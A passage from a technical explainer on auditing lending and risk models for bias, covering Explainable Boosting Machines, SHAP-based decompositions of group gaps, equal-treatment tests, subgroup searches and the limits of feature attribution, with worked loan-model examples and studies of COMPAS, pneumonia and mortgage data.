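The fraction in the first step is the learning rate. Nori and colleagues recommended a rate of 0.01 and up to 5,000 cycles for the best accuracy and readability. At such a low rate, the order of the features hardly matters.

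Visiting the features in turn also affects how an EBM divides credit between correlated features. Suppose an auditor fits an EBM to the proxy model's scores, 0.3 + 0.4H, using both group and home ownership. In the early cycles, group predicts the score well, so it gets some of the credit. Later cycles shift this credit to home ownership.

| Cycles, at a learning rate of 0.01 | Effect of group (G) | Effect of home ownership (H) |
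|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

With real data, fitting usually stops when accuracy on held-out cases stops improving, which may happen before the division of credit among features has stabilized. An effect of group in a fitted EBM may therefore come partly from a proxy. But if the bank used that EBM to score applicants, their scores would still depend on group.

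### Reading a curve for age or sex

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted the EBM's predecessor to pneumonia patients' records to predict who would die. Their age curve, in log-odds, is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70 and climbs to 0.35 at 86. The difference of 0.62 between a 40-year-old and an 86-year-old means that the model gives the older patient about 1.9 times the odds of dying, if their other features are the same and no pair table involves age. If their risk would be 10% with an age contribution of zero, the model predicts about 8% for the 40-year-old and 14% for the 86-year-old.

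The band around the curve shows one standard deviation in each direction across 100 resampled fits. It is fairly narrow around age 67, where the risk jumps, so the jump may be real. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement could have changed patients' activity or insurance. Above 100 the curve falls, but the band is wide and very few patients are over 95, so the fall is probably noise.

The band shows how much the curve might have differed with other training data, but the model always uses the fitted curve to make predictions. If a hospital used this model, the fall in the curve would lower the risk score of every patient over 100, even if the fall is noise.

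A feature with two values, such as sex, has two bars instead of a curve. In an EBM that reproduces the direct model, G contributes +0.1 for group 1 and −0.1 for group 0. The difference of 0.2 between the bars equals the result of a flip test, and each bar equals the interventional SHAP value for that group with all applicants as background data.

Error bars for two groups are easy to misread. When the groups are the same size and each fit is centered on zero, the two groups' scores always move in opposite directions by the same amount. If their one-standard-deviation error bars just fail to overlap, the difference between the scores is therefore only one standard deviation from zero, about half of what the usual 95% standard requires. The auditor can avoid this problem by calculating the difference in each resampled fit and reporting the spread of those differences.

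Resampling takes a lot of computing and may understate the uncertainty. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of trees with a moving average, which makes it possible to derive confidence intervals for each curve without resampling.

### The asthma curve

The pneumonia model is the best-known example of a flaw that such curves can reveal. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a simpler system with readable rules had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because of this prediction would have endangered them. The researchers rejected the neural networks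 because they could not tell what other such mistakes the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again wrongly linked asthma to lower risk, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower it. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

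They recognized the mistake because they knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. A reader has no similar knowledge to help them spot a mistake in a credit model's curve for home ownership.

### The interaction model

An EBM makes the interaction model's dependence on group easy to see. The baseline is the average score of 0.5. G contributes −0.1 for group 1 and +0.1 for group 0, and the length of the credit record (R) contributes nothing by itself. The table for the pair holds the rest:

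| | Long credit record (R = 1) | No long credit record (R = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Group 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

An applicant from group 1 with a long credit record scores 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6. In group 0, the same applicant would score 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4. The auditor can read off the result of every flip test this way. The auditor can also use the table to explain the SHAP values for an applicant from group 1 without a long credit record. SHAP splits the pair's −0.2 equally between the two features, so R gets −0.1 and G gets −0.2 in total, including its own −0.1.

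The EBM shows this pattern only if it includes the pair. Without the pair, the curves would reproduce just a fifth of the variation in scores and would suggest a small, uniform disadvantage for group 1. An auditor can choose which pairs to include and should include every pair that contains the sensitive feature. With 20 features, that is only 19 tables. An EBM would still miss a rule that depended on three features at once.

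There is also more than one way to divide the score between curves and tables. The formula 0.8 − 0.6G − 0.4R + 0.8GR gives the same scores as the interaction model, but G's own effect appears to be −0.6. Rewriting the formula with N = 1 for applicants without a long credit record gives 0.4 + 0.2G + 0.4N − 0.8GN, where G's own effect appears to be +0.2.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) solves this problem by moving the average of every row and column from the pair table into the curves. This "purification" leaves the predictions unchanged and produces the centered version above. EBMs need it less than other tree models because they fit the curves first, but Lengerich and colleagues found that it still changed some EBM curves.

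The purified result depends on the population used for the averages. If 90% of applicants had long credit records, G's own effect would be +0.06 for group 1 and −0.06 for group 0, the opposite direction from before. Lengerich and colleagues also found that such choices changed the size of some effects, and occasionally their sign, in models of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. An auditor should therefore state which population the averages refer to, and read a feature's curve together with every pair table that contains that feature.

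### Accuracy compared with boosted trees

The usual objection to transparent models is that they predict less well. *TabAbax* (2026) reports the October 2026 rankings from *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark for tabular data. The Elo ratings, as in chess, reflect how often each method beats the others across 51 datasets. The last column shows how far, on average, each method falls behind the best method on each dataset.

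| Method | Elo rating | Gap from the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |

LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost are the standard packages for boosted trees. LightGBM's 157-point lead implies that it beats the EBM on about seven datasets in ten, but the margins are often small. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.9094 for LightGBM and 0.9080 for EBMs on 24 real datasets. In *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025), an EBM with pairwise interactions slightly outperformed XGBoost at predicting the size of claims.

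Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on many tables. Such models now lead the rankings by a wide margin, so a bank that chooses an EBM may give up more accuracy than it would have a few years ago. The bank can measure the difference in accuracy by fitting both models to its own data.

### Replacing the black box

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for using transparent models. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation could replace the black box. If an explanation disagrees with the model in a tenth of cases, people cannot tell whether their own case is one of them, a problem that transparent models do not have.

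Rudin also argues that, when the features are meaningful, transparency does not reduce accuracy. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks had a 1% chance of entering each factor wrongly, over half of COMPAS forms would contain a mistake.

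The argument that transparent models can match black boxes in accuracy is weaker now that foundation models are so far ahead, although *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from keeping models secret and sees no remedy except policy. An outside auditor usually cannot make a company replace its model with a transparent one.

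Transparent models can also be too large to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, which predicts hospital readmissions and has more than 4,000 terms. To explain each patient's prediction, they listed the six terms that raised that patient's risk most. This list resembles a SHAP explanation, except that its numbers are exact. People can misread even short explanations, as data scientists have done with InterpretML's plots.

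Transparency alone does not show whether a model is fair. The proxy model is fully transparent, but its formula does not show that home ownership stands in for group. Amsterdam's experience using an EBM to screen welfare applications also shows that a readable model needs outcome tests. Rudin's argument is strongest for direct reliance, because a reader can check whether race is in the formula and how much weight it has.

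### Comparing a black box's scores with real outcomes

An auditor who has a company's scores but cannot run its model can still fit EBMs to them. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) fits two additive models to records that contain the features, the black box's scores and the actual outcomes. The mimic model predicts the scores, and the outcome model predicts the outcomes. The paper then puts both models on the same scale and compares their curves for each feature. If the mimic model's curve is higher than the outcome model's for one group, the black box rates that group as riskier than the recorded outcomes support.

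Tan and colleagues tested the approach on scores whose inputs they knew. For a published formula that scored police stops in New York, the mimic model recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero. Chicago's police published 16 features from the data behind a risk score and said which eight the score used. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

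Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS, using data that the news organization ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, Florida. The mimic and outcome models assigned similar risk based on the number of prior offenses. But compared with the outcome model, the mimic model assigned higher risk to African Americans and women, and lower risk to white people and men. They caution that the outcomes themselves may reflect discrimination.

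These differences don't prove that COMPAS uses race, because it might instead use other information correlated with race. Rudin makes this criticism of ProPublica's analysis, which fitted a model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

This could happen with the proxy model. If the auditor's records include home ownership, a fully fitted mimic model gives G no effect. If they don't, the mimic model's best predictions are 0.66 for group 1 and 0.34 for group 0. G then has an effect of 0.32 in the mimic model, even though the proxy model does not use G.

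Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing features. If a feature that affects both the scores and the outcomes is missing, it causes errors in both fitted models, so the errors should be correlated. In the proxy example, where 80% of home owners and 50% of other applicants repay, the correlation would be about 0.2. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores in the study.

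The mimic model also fitted the COMPAS scores poorly, with a typical error of two points on a ten-point scale. A random forest did no better, and adding data on 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a lack of data was probably not the main problem. The race result is therefore evidence of a difference in scores that the available features don't explain, but it doesn't show how COMPAS produces that difference.

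### Including or leaving out the sensitive feature

Tan and colleagues include race and sex when they fit a mimic model, because leaving them out would shift the bias onto correlated features, where it is harder to locate. The same reasoning applies to a bank's own EBM.

The bank can also fit the EBM with the sensitive feature and then set that feature's curve to zero, instead of deleting the feature before fitting. Because the curve is centered, this does not change the average score. In the direct model, it reduces the approval gap from 0.36 to 0.16, while deleting the feature and refitting reduces it only to 0.288. The effect on decisions is much smaller, with the difference in approval rates falling from 90 to 80 percentage points, because home owners are still above the threshold and other applicants are now all below it. An American lender would also need to determine whether fitting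 a model with race counts as using race as a variable.

The bank must also remove the pair tables that contain the sensitive feature. If it removed only G's curve from the interaction model, the four scores would become 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. Both groups would average 0.5, so the approval gap would disappear. But changing an applicant's group would still move the score by 0.4 and reverse the decision every time.

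Removing a sensitive feature can make predictions worse for the people the removal is meant to protect. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted EBMs to the Adult census data with and without sex as a feature. Leaving it out increased the prediction error by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. In the COMPAS data, leaving out race increased the error by 6% for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them, so this could easily be chance.

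### Editing a curve by hand

People can edit any curve in an EBM by changing the stored values. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana (2022) also proposes fixing the fall in risk above age 100 by preventing the curve from decreasing.

Whether a curve needs editing depends on the model's purpose. Caruana pointed out that the original pneumonia model is right for a health insurer, because patients with asthma did die less often under the care they received. A hospital would need to edit the same model before using it to decide who gets that care. A bank also needs a reason to edit a curve, because flattening the age curve could make predictions less accurate without making decisions fairer.

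Editing one curve does not change the others. If the model also includes asthma medication, for example, the medication's curve may still lower the predicted risk. Whoever makes the edit should check correlated features, then measure accuracy and group outcomes again.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about bias

An EBM's curves also depend on the fitting algorithm. Chang and colleagues compared several ways to fit additive models on ten datasets and found that the best had nearly the same accuracy but different curves. On the COMPAS data, they compared a normal EBM with a "best-first" version, which improves the most useful feature at each step instead of cycling through all of them. The normal EBM (AUC 0.743) showed clear effects of race and sex on reoffending, while the best-first version (AUC 0.745) showed almost none. A third model, with smooth curves (AUC 0.743), suggested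 strong racial bias.

An auditor who fitted only the best-first model might conclude that the data contained no racial bias. Chang and colleagues recommend the normal EBM for finding possible bias, because it spreads effects over more features and is less likely to attribute a sensitive feature's effect to a proxy.

Either method can mislead on the loan data. Suppose the true scores are 0.3 + 0.4H, as in the proxy model. Best-first fitting correctly gives G no effect, while a normal EBM that stops after 100 cycles gives it an effect of 0.13. But if the true scores are 0.3 + 0.1G + 0.3H, best-first fitting gives G no effect until H's effect reaches 0.2. If it stops there, it misses real reliance on group. The normal EBM is the better screening tool, but a race effect it finds still needs checking with other evidence.

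The uncertainty band does not capture this kind of disagreement, because every resampled fit uses the same algorithm. Chang and colleagues also tested the algorithms on data whose true curves they knew. EBMs sometimes showed sudden jumps where the true curve was smooth, and two other methods recovered the curves better in the worst case.

Later work has traced much of the problem to correlated inputs. If group and home ownership always matched, the data could not show which one determined the scores, and an EBM would split the effect equally between them because it takes turns between features. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) shows that weaker correlations cause similar problems. When the researchers replaced one of the true causes in simulated data with a correlated feature, the typical prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539.

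Zhang and colleagues also tested a penalty that discourages correlated curves. It reduced the correlation, but the curves still depended on each other in ways that made their separate effects hard to interpret. The researchers recommend showing experts several good models instead of one. An auditor could fit a normal EBM, a best-first version and a smooth additive model, and report the range of effects the three models give for race or sex.

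## Comparing explanations between groups

SHAP and LIME explain one score at a time. To find out which features produce an approval gap between two groups, an auditor can average each feature's attributions within each group and compare the averages.

### Dividing the gap among the features

An applicant's score equals the average score of the background data plus the SHAP values of all the features. If the auditor uses the same background data for everyone, that average cancels out when comparing the groups:

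gap = Σ (mean attribution of feature j in group 1 − mean attribution of feature j in group 0).

The differences for the individual features therefore add up exactly to the gap in average score. With all applicants as background data, interventional SHAP gives these results:

| Model and feature | Mean attribution, group 1 | Mean attribution, group 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model, G | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
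| Direct model, H | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Proxy model, G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy model, H | +0.16 | −0.16 | 0.32 |

These shares match the ones calculated earlier from the models' formulas. Conditional SHAP would instead give G half of the proxy model's gap.

The auditor can divide a gap in approval rates in the same way by explaining decisions instead of scores. The direct model's gap of 90 percentage points then consists of 50 points from G and 40 from H. LIME can't divide the gap exactly, because its coefficients don't have to add up to the score.

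In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) derived this decomposition by treating the gap as the payoff to be divided among the features. They also extended it to equalized odds, for which the auditor compares only people with the same actual outcome.

When a model that predicts income from the Adult census data was retrained to stop using sex, sex's share of the gap between groups fell to zero, but the shares of marital status and household relationship rose. The gap only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. Retraining can move shares from one feature to another, but their total falls only if the gap does.

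Begley and colleagues also calculated how much each feature contributed to accuracy. In the original model, marital status contributed the most and was also a major source of the gap. Comparing a feature's contributions to accuracy and to the gap shows how much accuracy a developer would give up to reduce the gap by dropping that feature.

### A simulation with known errors

*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a worked example in SHAP's documentation, tests the decomposition on 10,000 simulated borrowers. Men and women are equally likely to default, so any gap in predicted risk comes from an error in the data or the model. The example adds errors to women's records and fits a new boosted-tree model each time.

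| Error in women's records | Women's predicted risk compared with men's | Features with a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | About equal | None |
| Income under-reported | Higher | Reported income |
| Late payments under-reported | Lower | Late payments |
| Defaults under-reported | About equal | None |
| Defaults under-reported, with a shopping score added as an input | Lower | Shopping score |
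| The same, with job history also under-reported | About equal | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |

The decomposition identified the faulty feature when the error was in income or late payments. But according to the documentation, it would have given the same result if women really had earned less. An auditor needs outside evidence, such as tax records, to tell a reporting error from a real difference.

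Under-reporting women's defaults had no effect at first because none of the four inputs was noticeably correlated with sex. The model could not learn that women's defaults were recorded differently, and the decomposition gave no sign that the records were wrong. Adding the shopping score, which is correlated with sex, let the model reproduce the error. The decomposition then pointed to the shopping score, although the score was accurate.

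In the last case, the two errors canceled out, so an ordinary check of the gap found nothing, but the decomposition revealed both. The errors still matter to individuals, because women who didn't shop at that store got worse scores than they should have.

To test whether the fault is in a feature or in the recorded outcomes, the example adds sex as an input and refits the model. The shopping score's share moves to sex, while job history's share does not change. The documentation therefore attributes the shopping score's share to the faulty default records and job history's share to the faulty job histories.

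This works in the simulation because the true default rates are equal. In real data, sex's share could also reflect a real difference in repayment or the effect of a missing feature. Even in the simulation, it reflects more than the error in the default records. Women's job histories are under-reported, so a woman is a better risk than a man with the same reported history, and a model given applicants' sex can learn this too.

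### The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

Economists have divided gaps between groups in a similar way since the 1970s, mostly to study wages. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition fits a separate regression to each group. According to *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017), the "explained" part of the gap is due to differences in the groups' characteristics, such as education, and the "unexplained" part is the rest. In a linear regression, the unexplained part comes from differences between the two groups' formulas.

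In the direct model, the formula is 0.5 + 0.2H for group 1 and 0.3 + 0.2H for group 0. The difference in home ownership explains 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the gap, and the other 0.20 is unexplained. SHAP also assigns 0.16 to H and 0.20 to G. An explained gap isn't necessarily justified, since home ownership explains the proxy model's entire gap.

The explained portion can depend on which group's formula the analyst uses. Suppose 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 have long credit records, and the bank uses the interaction model. A long record adds 0.4 to a score in group 1 and subtracts 0.4 in group 0. The difference in credit records then explains +0.16 of the gap with group 1's formula and −0.16 with group 0's.

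*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) shows that the choice of which group's formula to use can reverse a study's conclusions. Treating the two choices as players in a Shapley game averages their results, which can hide two large effects with opposite signs. SHAP has the same problem here and gives credit record a share of zero. An auditor who suspects an interaction should report the results for each group's formula as well as the average.

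*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) extends the economists' method to black-box models. It pairs members of the two groups, builds hybrid cases from their features, and uses Shapley values to separate the effect of differences in the groups' characteristics from the effect of treating the same characteristics differently.

### Signed and absolute averages

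A feature's effects can also cancel out within a group. When the bank in the previous section deleted G's curve from the interaction model but kept the pair table, the remaining model scored applicants at 0.7 when G equals R and 0.3 otherwise. In each group, G's attribution is +0.1 for half the applicants and −0.1 for the other half, so the mean is zero in both groups even though flipping G changes every applicant's decision.

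The mean absolute attribution does detect this reliance, but it is the same as in the direct and interaction models:

| Model | Mean attribution of G, group 1 | Mean attribution of G, group 0 | Mean absolute attribution of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interaction | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 when G equals R | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Papanikou and colleagues found that averaging the absolute values of LIME coefficients on the Adult data also hid the direction of effects. Sex seemed about equally important for men and women by this measure, but the signed averages showed that it mostly lowered women's scores.

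Mean absolute attributions also depend on group sizes. In the direct model, the mean absolute attribution of G is 0.2 × 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of applicants in group 1. If group 1 grows from half of the applicants to 90%, this value falls from 0.10 to 0.036, even though a flip test still changes every score by 0.2 and the groups' signed means still differ by 0.2. A feature that strongly affects a small minority can therefore rank low on a bar plot.

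Attempts to make a model fair can produce offsetting effects. When Begley and colleagues corrected their income model to bring the gap close to zero, the effects of sex and household relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and other features. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) likewise report in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* that credit models with fair outcomes can still apply different reasoning to individuals. An auditor should look at signed means, absolute means and the spread of attributions in each group, and use flip tests to check any feature whose signed and absolute means disagree.

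### Race in mortgage decisions

Two studies of American mortgage data reached different conclusions about the same kind of model. In *Countering racial discrimination in algorithmic lending*, Agarwal, Muckley and Neelakantan (2023) trained models on 157,269 New York applications from 2017 to predict which ones lenders declined. About 8% of the applicants were African American and the rest were white. Race accounted for about 33% of the total SHAP attributions in a logistic regression but only 4% in a random forest. Because the random forest was also at least as accurate as the regression, Agarwal et al. called it "ethically preferable".

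Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, contrast this with a 2025 study by Babaei, Giudici and Neelakantan. That study found that race had little influence on a random forest overall, but a large influence among applications for large loans. In an earlier workshop paper, *Shapley values and fairness* (Giudici and Neelakantan, 2024), two of the same researchers divided the New York applications at the median loan amount and reported these shares for race:

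| Model | All loans | Smaller loans | Larger loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34% | 13% | 43% |
| Random forest | 3% | 1% | 91% |

The jump from 3% to 91% is a good reason to examine large loans separately, but it doesn't show how the original forest treated people who applied for them. Giudici and Neelakantan fitted a new forest to each half of the data, and race may matter more in the new forest for large loans than it did in the original.

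A feature's share of the total attribution can also mislead. In the direct model, G and H have equal mean absolute attributions, so G's share is 50%. If the auditor fits a new model to home owners only, H no longer varies and G's share rises to 100%, although its effect on the score is still 0.2.

The way Agarwal and colleagues combined the attributions is a more basic problem. They summed each feature's signed SHAP values over all applicants, then took the absolute value of the total. In an additive model, these values sum to zero over the background population, because each one measures a difference from that population's average. In the direct model, for example, G's total is zero. The totals in the study may therefore mostly reflect sampling error or a mismatch between the applicants and the background data.

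The study's results support this suspicion. In logistic regressions fitted to three differently balanced versions of the data, the coefficient on loan purpose was always 0.96 or 0.97, but the SHAP total for loan purpose was 467 in one version and −53,261 in another. Giudici and Neelakantan followed the same general method, so their percentages are uncertain too.

A small share for race is also weak evidence about outcomes. Atif and Giudici fitted models without race to the same kind of data and found that the random forest's predicted denial rates differed by 21 percentage points between groups, compared with 1.5 points for logistic regression. But the logistic regression predicted very few denials, and its rate for one group was 11.4 times its rate for the other, compared with 1.7 times for the random forest. All four types of model failed a test of whether prediction errors were distributed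 equally across groups.

To study a segment, an auditor should explain the original model and take the background data from that segment. In the interaction model, for example, the gap among applicants with long credit records is 0.2 in favor of group 1. If the background includes everyone, SHAP attributes this whole gap to the credit record, even though everyone in the segment has a long record. If the background includes only people with long records, SHAP correctly attributes the gap to G. Among applicants without long records, the same procedure attributes −0.6 to G, which matches the flip test.

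### Predicting group from SHAP values

Averages can miss differences that are visible in the full set of attributions. The test that predicts group from a model's SHAP values, which Ferrara describes, comes from Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*. They define "equal treatment" to mean that the SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups. To test for it, an auditor follows three steps:

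1. Calculate SHAP values for people whose group is known, leaving out the value for the sensitive feature itself.
2. Use some of these people to fit a second model, called the inspector, that predicts group from the SHAP values.
3. Measure the inspector's AUC on the others, and test whether it differs from 0.5 by more than chance would allow.

If the distributions are identical, any inspector has an AUC of 0.5, apart from sampling error. An AUC reliably above 0.5 therefore shows that they differ. An AUC near 0.5 doesn't show that they are identical, because the inspector may be too simple to find a difference. Software for the test includes a Python class documented in nobias' *Fairness Audits*.

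Mougan and colleagues also prove that equal treatment implies demographic parity. Each score is a constant plus the sum of its SHAP values, so if the SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups, the scores must too. But this proof requires the SHAP values of every input. If the model uses the sensitive feature, leaving out its value breaks the guarantee, as the best possible inspector's results on the loan models show:

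| Model | Gap in average score | AUC without G's SHAP value | AUC with G's SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.36 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Proxy | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Interaction | −0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 when G equals R | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without G's value, the test misses the interaction model. The auditor should therefore run it both ways whenever the sensitive feature is an input.

The last model passes either way, although changing an applicant's group would always reverse the decision. In each group, half the applicants have SHAP values of +0.1 for both G and R, and the other half have −0.1 for both. Because these distributions are identical, the model meets Mougan and colleagues' definition of equal treatment. But the applicants with positive values have long credit records in group 1 and short ones in group 0.

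The definition can also be too strict. An additive model satisfies the definition only if the features it uses carry no information about group membership. A bank that scored everyone by the same income formula would fail whenever incomes differed between groups. The test is therefore better at detecting reliance on proxies than at showing that people were treated unequally in the ordinary sense.

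In a simulation, Mougan and colleagues gave a model a feature that was correlated with group but irrelevant to the outcome. An inspector that predicted group from the inputs raised a false alarm, while one that used SHAP values stayed close to 0.5, which is chance level. On American census data, the SHAP inspector distinguished racial groups better than an inspector that used only the predicted incomes. Education contributed strongly to the difference, and hours worked contributed less.

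### Searching many subgroups

A model can rely on a feature mainly for people of one particular race, sex and age, and comparing explanations between whole races or sexes may not reveal this. The number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of sensitive features. Ten yes-or-no features give 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible subgroups besides the whole population, because for each feature a subgroup can include only people with a yes, only people with a no, or both.

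Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, developed a way to search collections of subgroups without checking every one. The method looks for the subgroup in which a feature's average attribution differs most from its average over everyone, subject to limits on the subgroup's size. It solves a series of weighted classification problems, each of which proposes a subgroup. They tested it on four datasets with several explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. In about half of the cases, combinations of sensitive features revealed larger differences than any single sensitive feature did.

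In the COMPAS data, the search found that the number of prior offenses had an unusually large effect on predictions for a subgroup made up mostly of Native American and African American men. This subgroup was about 9% of the training data. But the model was only about 1% less accurate for the subgroup, with a false positive rate about 1% higher. The researchers acknowledge that a difference in importance does not necessarily mean the model is unfair. They suggest using these differences to decide what to investigate, such as whether police treated these men differently and so distorted their records.

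A search this large also finds differences that are due to chance. If an auditor tested all 59,048 subgroups at the usual 5% level and the model treated them all alike, about 3,000 would still appear to differ. To guard against this, Chang, Fishman and Neel checked their results on data they had not used in the search, and the differences persisted. An auditor can do the same by searching one half of the data and testing only a few of the most suspicious subgroups on the other half. Testing five subgroups at the 1% level keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%.

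Small subgroups remain a problem even when the auditor chooses them in advance. In the proxy model, the 95% confidence interval for home ownership's share of the gap is about 0.32 ± 0.03 with a sample of 100 people from each group, but widens to roughly ± 0.11 with ten from each. Ferrara warns that fixed thresholds produce false alarms in small groups and miss real differences in large ones, and recommends calculating the smallest disparity detectable in a subgroup of a given size. If that is larger than the disparity the auditor cares about, finding no difference is not evidence that the model treats the subgroup fairly.

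## Checking what a small or zero attribution proves

If a model doesn't use a feature, interventional SHAP gives that feature an attribution of zero, and so does LIME, apart from sampling noise. But a model can also rely heavily on a sensitive feature that has an attribution of zero, so an auditor who finds a zero for "race" or "sex" needs further evidence before concluding that the model ignores it.

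### A zero for a feature that decides the outcome

In the interaction model, an applicant from group 1 with a long credit record scores 0.6 and gets the loan. With all applicants as background data, SHAP works from these averages:

| Features kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| G | (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4 |
| R | (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5 |
| G and R | 0.6 |

Adding G first lowers the average score by 0.1, and adding it after R raises the score by 0.1. SHAP averages these two effects, so G's attribution is exactly zero. R gets +0.1, which is the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average. A waterfall plot would therefore show the credit record as the only reason for the approval. But changing G in a flip test lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4, and the bank refuses the loan.

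In the EBM version of the model, G's own effect is −0.1 for group 1. SHAP adds half of the 0.2 from the pair table, which brings G's attribution to zero. The two effects cancel in the same way for every applicant with a long credit record. For half of the bank's applicants, SHAP gives group membership zero attribution even though changing the applicant's group would reverse the decision.

The auditor would find no warning elsewhere in the SHAP output. A bank that ignored group and scored everyone at 0.4 + 0.2R would also have an average score of 0.5 and give this applicant 0.6, with attributions of 0 for G and 0.1 for R. The two explanations are identical, even though only one of the models uses group membership.

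Changing SHAP's settings helps in some cases. G's attribution rises to +0.1 when the background data contains only applicants with long credit records, and to +0.25 when SHAP explains the decision instead of the score. It stays at zero when the background data contains only group 0, although that seems the natural comparison for a complaint about unequal treatment.

For tree models, the auditor can also calculate SHAP interaction values, which split each attribution into the feature's own effect and its share of each interaction. For this applicant, G's attribution of zero would split into −0.1 and +0.1. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* uses SHAP interaction values to interpret a diabetes model.

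A feature with a small attribution can also change the decision for someone near the threshold. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to the scores of group 1, and an applicant from that group scores 0.51. G's attribution is only 0.01 and would rank near the bottom of most plots, but the same applicant would score 0.49 in group 0 and be turned down. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 2% of decisions depend on group. A flip test on 300 random applicants would almost certainly find at least one such decision.

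### Why attributions can do no better than guessing

The two models with identical explanations illustrate a general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that SHAP and similar methods can fail to improve on random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model behaves near a particular case. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

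- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score of the background data.
- **Linearity:** if the score is a sum of separate contributions from the features, the method explains each contribution separately.

Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

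When the score is a sum of one curve per feature, these properties leave only one possible attribution for feature j:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

The attribution is the height of the feature's curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average height over the background data. The formula does not include the curve's slope, which determines how the score responds to a small change in the feature.

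For example, suppose the ages in the background data are spread evenly from 20 to 70, and an auditor wants to know whether getting slightly older would lower a 55-year-old applicant's score. Each of these curves has an average of zero and a height of −0.1 at age 55:

| Contribution of age to the score | Attribution of age at 55 | Effect of one more year |
|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily from +0.25 at 20 to −0.25 at 70 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
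| +0.1 below 45, −0.1 from 45 on | −0.1 | 0 |
| Rises from −0.15 at 50 to −0.05 at 60, and is +0.025 at all other ages | −0.1 | +0.01 |

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the auditor's problem as a hypothesis test. The auditor uses a rule to decide from the attributions whether the score falls with age. The rule's sensitivity is the probability of a yes when the score does fall with age, and its specificity is the probability of a no when it doesn't. Both are worst-case probabilities across the models under consideration. Someone who ignored the attributions and answered yes 30% of the time would have a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, and the two add up to 100% for any such guesser.

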